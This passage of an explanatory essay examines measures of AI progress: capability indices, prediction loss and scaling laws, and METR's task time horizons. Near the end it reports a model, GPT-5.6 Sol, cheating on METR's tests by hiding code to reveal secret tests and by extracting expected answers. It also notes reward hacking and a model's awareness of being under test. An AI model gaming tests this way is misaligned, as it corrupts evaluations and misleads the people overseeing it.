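| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| Normal | 1.28 | 1.04 |

Progress seems to be speeding up under the logistic curve, where the later gain is slightly larger than the earlier one, but slowing down under the normal curve, where it is almost a fifth smaller. We can't tell from the three scores which curve is right. Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, since most models score near the middle on at least a few of them, and the two curves have nearly the same shape there. The choice of curve therefore matters more for the gap between two neighbouring models than for the rise since 2023.

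A more serious objection is that benchmarks and models shape each other, since designers choose tasks that separate the current models. If progress slowed and designers responded with benchmarks that each covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores on each new benchmark would still climb from near zero to near 100% within a year or two, as before. The index is supposed to correct for this by giving narrower benchmarks a higher steepness, so that the same rise in score counts for less. But this correction assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, only shifted or stretched. If the shapes differ, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

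The estimates also change as new results are added. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini was 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but in the September 2026 data it was 44%. On a true interval scale, changing the zero or the unit would not affect that percentage. The shift is small compared with the whole trend, but large enough to matter when judging whether a particular release was a big step.

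### Did the axis tilt?

The index might also have sped up because the mix of tests changed. The many new benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, programming and problems with many steps, which reasoning models are good at. If models gained 2 units of knowledge and 6 units of reasoning every year, an index that was three-quarters knowledge and one-quarter reasoning would rise by 3 units a year. If new tests reversed those weights, the index would rise by 5 units a year, two-thirds faster, even though neither skill was improving any faster than before.

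Critics add that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as one would expect if the axis had tilted towards the skills on which newer models differ most. This suggests a tilt but doesn't prove it, since newer benchmarks could be steeper for other reasons. A tilt might even improve the index. If harder work depends more on reasoning, an index that gives reasoning more weight at the top of the scale may track useful ability better than one with fixed weights. But if the axis has tilted, it would be wrong to read the bend as a change in the speed of one unchanging quantity.

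Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up on four measures of AI capability. It compares how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, predict results not used to fit them. Progress sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics questions. On these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the data do not determine an exact rate.

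Only WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not speed up. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, and notes that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The result also fits the critics' explanation, because WeirdML is one test and a change in the mix of benchmarks can't bend its trend. The other three measures combine several sets of tasks. If the newer or harder sets separate models more finely, all three trends could bend for the same artificial reason, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

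A benchmark that stays the same for years would be better evidence, but most saturate too soon. ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks date from 2019, is an exception, and its scores also jumped when reasoning models arrived. New tests are therefore unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, at least for problems of that kind. The size and breadth of the speed-up are much less certain. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures are mostly in mathematics and programming, two fields especially suited to reinforcement learning.

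### A common factor among models need not include people

A general factor depends on which test takers are in the sample. If researchers added chess programs, calculators and AlphaGo, the correlations would weaken, because each of these does one thing very well and can't do the other tasks. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field. Developers build today's language models in similar ways, train them on much of the same text and aim them at the same customers, so it isn't surprising that the models tend to do poorly on the same tasks.

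*g* describes differences among people, who resemble one another, but people and models find different tasks hard. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 were easy for people, yet language models failed at them for years. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer most of MMLU's questions, which almost no individual could do. ARC-AGI-1 would therefore have placed a typical person well above GPT-4 on the index, while MMLU would have placed them well below it. No single value of *C* for a typical person fits both results, so extending the trend line can't give a date at which AI reaches human ability in general.

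## Prediction loss as a general yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs a steady supply of new benchmarks, and changing the mix of benchmarks can change its trend. Prediction loss, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, needs no benchmarks, and researchers who study scaling laws have long relied on it. It has a real zero, saturates far more slowly than a test with right and wrong answers, and has fallen along curves smooth enough for developers to forecast. If any single number can represent machine intelligence, prediction loss is a strong candidate.

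### Loss, perplexity and compression

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the error is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. Pretraining loss is the average of these errors over a long text.

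Suppose a model predicts a four-token text, giving each correct token in turn a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. With base-2 logarithms, its errors are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so its loss is 2 bits per token. Its perplexity is 2², or 4, so it is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which makes the two losses 1.39 and 0.69 but leaves the perplexities unchanged.

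Loss also measures compression. The engineer Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that predicting a message makes it possible to store it in less space, by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. The four tokens would take about 8 bits to store using the first model's predictions and about 4 using the second's. Halving the loss therefore halves the storage, whatever the base of the logarithm, so loss, unlike the capabilities index, is on a ratio scale.

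No model can reduce its loss on ordinary text to zero. If a document records a hundred tosses of a fair coin, even a perfect predictor has a loss of one bit on every toss. This unavoidable part of the loss is the entropy of the text.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Ten times as many parameters, with enough data, cut the loss by about 16%. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on making models larger, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8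 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice wasted compute. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and far less data, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%. Their formula for the loss is

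*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data.

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points from one of the original paper's charts and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team traced the fault to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected values are *E* = 1.82 (the floor, up from 1.69), *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366. They better support the advice to scale size and data together.

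With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so each row uses about a hundred times as much compute as the row above.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.848 |

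The first hundredfold rise in compute cuts the loss by 0.20, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.04. The gains keep shrinking but never stop, and a millionfold rise in compute lowers the loss by only 15%. The last two rows are also extrapolations far beyond the models used for the fit.

Such formulas predict well when the training recipe is fixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

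### From predicting text to general ability

Proponents do not usually care about predicting text for its own sake. Their argument for treating loss as a measure of general ability has three steps:

1. Text records most of what people know, and much of how they reason.
2. Past a certain point, a model can predict text better only by acquiring the knowledge and reasoning behind it.
3. So a model's average loss over a wide range of text tracks its general ability.

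Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated the second step with a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. A model that has learned only grammar can predict that a name comes next, but a model has to follow the plot to give the right name a high probability.

The task of predicting human writing has no ceiling at human ability, though a common objection is that a model trained on it can at best become as clever as the writers. Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives a good counterexample. Somewhere on the web there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise the product to predict the primes, which is far harder. Nothing guarantees, however, that training will take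 a model beyond human ability.

Measurements support the third step for pretrained models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks. It also measured how well each model compressed recent web text, computer code and mathematical papers. The correlations between compressed size and average benchmark score in the matching field were about −0.95, so the models that compressed better almost always scored higher, and the points lay close to a straight line. But the "intelligence" in the title is an average of benchmark scores, so it has all the faults of those benchmarks.

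Compression learned from text carries over to images and sound. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla to compress pieces of photographs to 43% of their original size and recorded speech to 16%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 59%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30%. These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which is much larger than the files it compressed. Still, the result is hard to explain if Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, learned only facts about words.

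The weakest part of this yardstick is the averaging, because loss gives every token equal weight and the tokens people would pay for are rare. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a proof, and a new model gives it a probability of 50% where the old one gave it 1%. The loss on that token falls by 3.9 (in natural logarithms), but the average loss falls by only 0.004. If another model merely raises its probability from 90% to 91% on half of all tokens, such as punctuation and common phrases, the average falls by more, 0.0055.

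A lower loss is good evidence of wider ability when developers achieve it by making the same kind of model bigger, because such models tend to improve on all sorts of tokens together. It is poorer evidence when developers change the training data or method, since these changes can affect the loss on some tokens far more than on others.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the scaling laws into a widely read forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted orders of magnitude of effective compute, estimating that physical training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or threefold, and that better algorithms added about another half. He rated GPT-2 (2019) as roughly as able as a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart secondary-school pupil, with about five orders of magnitude between them. His forecast, which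 he wrote only required "believing in straight lines on a graph", was that about five more would arrive by the end of 2027 and should bring a similar jump in ability, enough for a model to do the work of an AI researcher.

The forecast also depended on what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", meaning changes such as reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tool use that let a model apply abilities it already has.

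The prediction of another large jump has held up well. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that AI now contributes ideas for OpenAI's pretraining algorithms, and that OpenAI's models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for years. The line for physical compute has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, though Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary.

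Anthropic's figures are further from the trend line. Aschenbrenner put GPT-4's training compute between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Three years of growth at half an order of magnitude a year would bring the best models to between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷. But Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models were the most capable in the world when they came out. Jared Kaplan, also at Anthropic, attributes this to algorithms improving so fast that they came to account for most of the growth in ability.

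The total may well have been right even though the mix was wrong, with algorithms making up for the missing compute. But this is hard to check, because forecasters can count physical operations but must infer an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress from how well models perform. If they can credit any surprising gain to algorithms afterwards, the total can hardly turn out wrong. The count is a useful summary of inputs, but testing it requires a separate measure of ability, and comparisons with schoolchildren are not precise enough for that.

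### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the industry use prediction loss as that shared measure. He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. To support the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, although the figures help its competitors.

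OpenAI measured every model on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. This guards against contamination. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team already preferred such code to public benchmarks for that reason.

The losses, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, line up with abilities as follows, in the summary by 杨:

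| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet released) | New abilities that nobody can name in advance |

With natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 at a loss of 0.76. On this measure, going from a chatbot that could hold a conversation to a system that solves open problems reduced the uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1.

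Progress on this scale was uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models.

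Some of the bend could be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that OpenAI measured loss on code, which developers have recently emphasised in training, and OpenAI admits that its set of held-out text is small. Anthropic's curve also bends and comes from different data, which makes a pure artefact less likely. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November, a rate of about 0.043 a year. The pace therefore about doubled, far short of OpenAI's sevenfold increase, and including an internal model probably makes the recent pace look faster than releases alone would.

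Either acceleration is consistent with the scaling law, which relates loss to resources using constants that hold for one training recipe. The constants change when researchers find a better recipe, so loss can fall smoothly with compute but unevenly over calendar time. A doubling law would have to hold over calendar time.

OpenAI also attached the threshold labels in the table afterwards. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will come next, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as writing that people may not even be testing for it today.

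### Comparing one developer with another

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. This requires comparing models from different companies, and raw loss is badly suited to that.

Davidmanheim noticed that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each needing 12 bits to encode it. If one cuts the sentence into six tokens and the other into eight, their losses are 2 and 1.5 bits per token. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and OpenAI researchers replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

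Choosing the text is a harder problem. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's data and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's, but the two companies use different text and different units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. A shared set of text would fix this for as long as everyone kept it out of their training data.

The choice of text seems to matter less for prediction loss than the choice of tasks did for universal intelligence. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on nine sets of recent text, grouped into web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The results for the three groups correlated strongly, so loss on one kind of text is a fair guide to loss on another, at least among those models.

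### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan (2026), who led the work on scaling laws at OpenAI in 2020, answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning.

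Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores some models differently from the public version. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 reports. The two companies' loss values are on different scales.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
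| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models predict text equally well, yet the last scores more than ten points higher on the index than the first. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, about a year and a half of progress at the public index's recent pace, while loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores much lower than o3. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

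Anthropic has an interest in this debate, but Epoch AI's public index shows the same pattern. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 (interval 131.4 to 139.3) and o3 scores 146.8 (interval 143.9 to 148.9). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain why o3 ranks higher.

A proponent of loss can object that loss describes only the pretrained model, while o3 has also had a great deal of further training. This is correct, and it preserves the claim that the underlying ability comes from prediction. But a law of machine intelligence would have to describe the ability of the finished system, because that is what people use. Reinforcement learning also has its own scaling curves. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear improvement from it, which means that performance rises by about the same amount each time the effort is multiplied by a fixed factor. A full account of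 ability would therefore need at least two inputs, instead of the one that scaling-law proponents offer.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. This seems about right for frontier models, since a developer can usually turn a very good predictor into a good assistant, but it is not a strict rule. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes small home-made models that beat OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model on loss but did worse once Thomas had trained them to follow instructions. Thomas suspected this was because OpenAI had used much more training data than the scaling laws recommend for a model of that size.

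Kaplan's other objections are to using loss to set a limit that companies must obey. A company could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how training slows down near the end, or by measuring loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers never see loss, so they would not object. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, no matter how capable it is otherwise. A poor score on the capabilities index is harder to fake, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

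A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because flaws in the rewards can teach a model to pursue scores rather than what its developers want. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it might be under test. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

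### How much progress loss leaves out

The cases in Kaplan's table show that loss can miss progress, but Kaplan chose them to make that point. Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses across 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. After adjustment for differences in tokens, loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

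At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress without better prediction was about 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, even a strictly enforced cap on loss could only halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the closed models at the frontier, particularly if a cap left companies no other way to improve.

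The release date in this formula stands for everything that changed over time except loss. That includes better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also any tuning to the benchmarks in the index, so some of the 6.9 points may not be real ability. The share also varies a lot by period. From GPT-4o to o3, nearly all of OpenAI's progress on the index happened at a fixed loss. In 2026, loss fell about seven times as fast as before, but the index did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's report on METR's analysis.

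### The floor and the doubling law

The scaling law implies a halving law only for the part of the loss above the floor, which is the sum of the two penalty terms. With the corrected constants, halving both terms takes roughly seven times the parameters and seven times the data. This requires about fifty times the compute, or between five and six doublings. If frontier training compute kept doubling every five to six months, as it did from 2010 to 2024, this part of the loss would halve every two to three years.

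Using this requires knowing where the floor is, which nobody does, and 杨 lists the unknown entropy of text among the limits that Pachocki concedes. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, the part above it fell from 0.31 to 0.16, or by about half. If the floor is 0.3, that part fell from 0.61 to 0.46, or by about a quarter.

Pachocki adds that when loss is near its floor, a tiny fall could bring a huge gain in intelligence. This is possible, since a model may learn to predict the rare and difficult tokens last. If so, loss would be a poor measure for a doubling law, because equal drops in loss would bring very different gains in intelligence depending on how close the loss was to the floor.

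The recent linear decline in OpenAI's prediction loss will have to slow in any case. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.761 would reach zero in about five years, which would require a model to predict with certainty every token of code that programmers had not yet written. If the lowest achievable loss is above zero, the decline would end sooner.

Even with a known floor, converting loss into ability would require a second law, and the relationship between the two has not been constant. At Anthropic, a fall of 0.01 in loss went with a gain of about 10 points on the company's index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, and about 7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose 10 points with no measurable fall in loss. A loss curve that follows a regular law is good evidence that more training with the same recipe will keep producing models that predict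 a wide range of text better, and probably models with wider abilities. It doesn't give a doubling time for those abilities, because ratios between index scores aren't meaningful either.

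## The length of tasks AI can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. Unlike prediction loss, which describes a model before its developers have finished it, the time horizon describes how the finished model performs. It is the measure of AI that people most often compare with Moore's law. METR plots time horizons against the release dates of leading models, and on a logarithmic axis the points rise in a nearly straight line, with a bend around 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the New York Times has likened the chart to Moore's law. Campaigners have also used the chart to argue for slowing AI development.

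### From human times to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. They chose length because AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than with any single step, according to METR's announcement of the paper.

METR's January 2026 task suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts the tasks several times without help, and a program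 marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*).

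Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, and the natural logarithms of those odds are 1.386 and −1.386. Four hours is 15 minutes doubled four times, so *β* is 2.773/4, or 0.693. Since log₂ 15 is 3.907, *α* is 1.386 + 0.693 · 3.907, or 4.094. The horizon is then 2^(4.094/0.693), which is 60 minutes.

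| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

With this value of *β*, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). This is the Rasch model again, with human time *t* as the difficulty and the horizon *h* as the ability. A model with a two-hour horizon and the same *β* would have twice the odds on every task in the table.

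Real models have different values of *β*. According to Alexander Barry's analysis for METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was little more than an hour. Its odds of success therefore fell by only about a third each time task length doubled. When two models' curves have different slopes, one model's 50% horizon can be twice the other's while its 80% horizon is a quite different multiple of the other's.

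### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore much less useful for predicting success on a particular two-hour task than the 50% figure suggests.

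METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who have never seen the project before. A new employee or a freelancer could finish a two-hour task in two hours, but someone who knows the code well may need far less time. A task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each repair exposes the next fault.

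Many users need better than even odds of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but it reads this off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon instead of measuring it independently. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall. METR (2026) acknowledges this limitation and adds that the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought. A horizon also applies only to tasks like the ones in the suite, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

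### The changing doubling time

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, added 73 tasks and removed 15. The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, but the more recent trend became steeper.

| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Revised, with old estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
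| Since 2023 | Original, 170 tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised, 228 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original, 170 tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised, 228 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time depends as much on the task suite as on the period measured. On the original suite, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. On the revised suite, the figures were 3.5 and 214 minutes. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled every 6.2 months between them on the original suite and every 4.9 months on the revised one. METR considers the revised suite better, but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

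The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year, and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse on the update's tests of judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

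The time horizon has kept doubling since 2019, but the doubling time has shortened, which is why some forecasters expect it to keep shrinking. The doubling time in Moore's law also changed, but it lengthened from one year to two.

### The ceiling, and a model that cheated

A horizon is hard to measure when the model fails too few tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. If its odds of success halve with each doubling in task length, its success rate will fall to 50% at 64 hours. If the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, it will reach 50% at 32 hours. Researchers have to estimate the slope from shorter tasks and assume that it continues. The revised suite of January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

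Barry uses Opus 4.6 to show how fragile the estimates had become. Changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Both lower estimates are within the published uncertainty, which for recent models is often a factor of two in either direction.

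A different problem arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case Sol's trial submissions contained code it had hidden there to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR said its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

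新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026) gives the two results as 11.3 and 270 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 11,400 hours. The results are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Neither way of counting is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task but might have done it without the shortcut. Chip makers never had this problem, since a circuit can't affect how its components are counted.

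### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain too. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects that many of them are guesses and that the tasks are unrealistic. The first complaint is fair for long tasks. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had successfully completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Barry's rough analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired contractors on tasks taken from METR's code.

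METR's defenders reply that an error of this kind can leave the doubling time unchanged. If every human time is too long by a factor *c*, every horizon is too long by the same factor. Since log₂(*ch*) = log₂ *h* + log₂ *c*, the whole line moves up but keeps its slope. If the human times were all ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the chart shows, or one year later at 3.6 months per doubling.

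In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the times humans took to complete the tasks through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

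An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. The data probably already contain one, since the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be those whose times are too high. Barry guesses that correcting for this would lower the newest models' horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler suggests there could be an error in the opposite direction, because METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short. The public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

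The trend would hold even if either error were large. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the later figure should be 30% lower and the earlier one is right, the doubling time becomes 5.0 months. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, it becomes 4.1 months. It would return to seven months only if the long times were almost six times too high and the short ones were correct.

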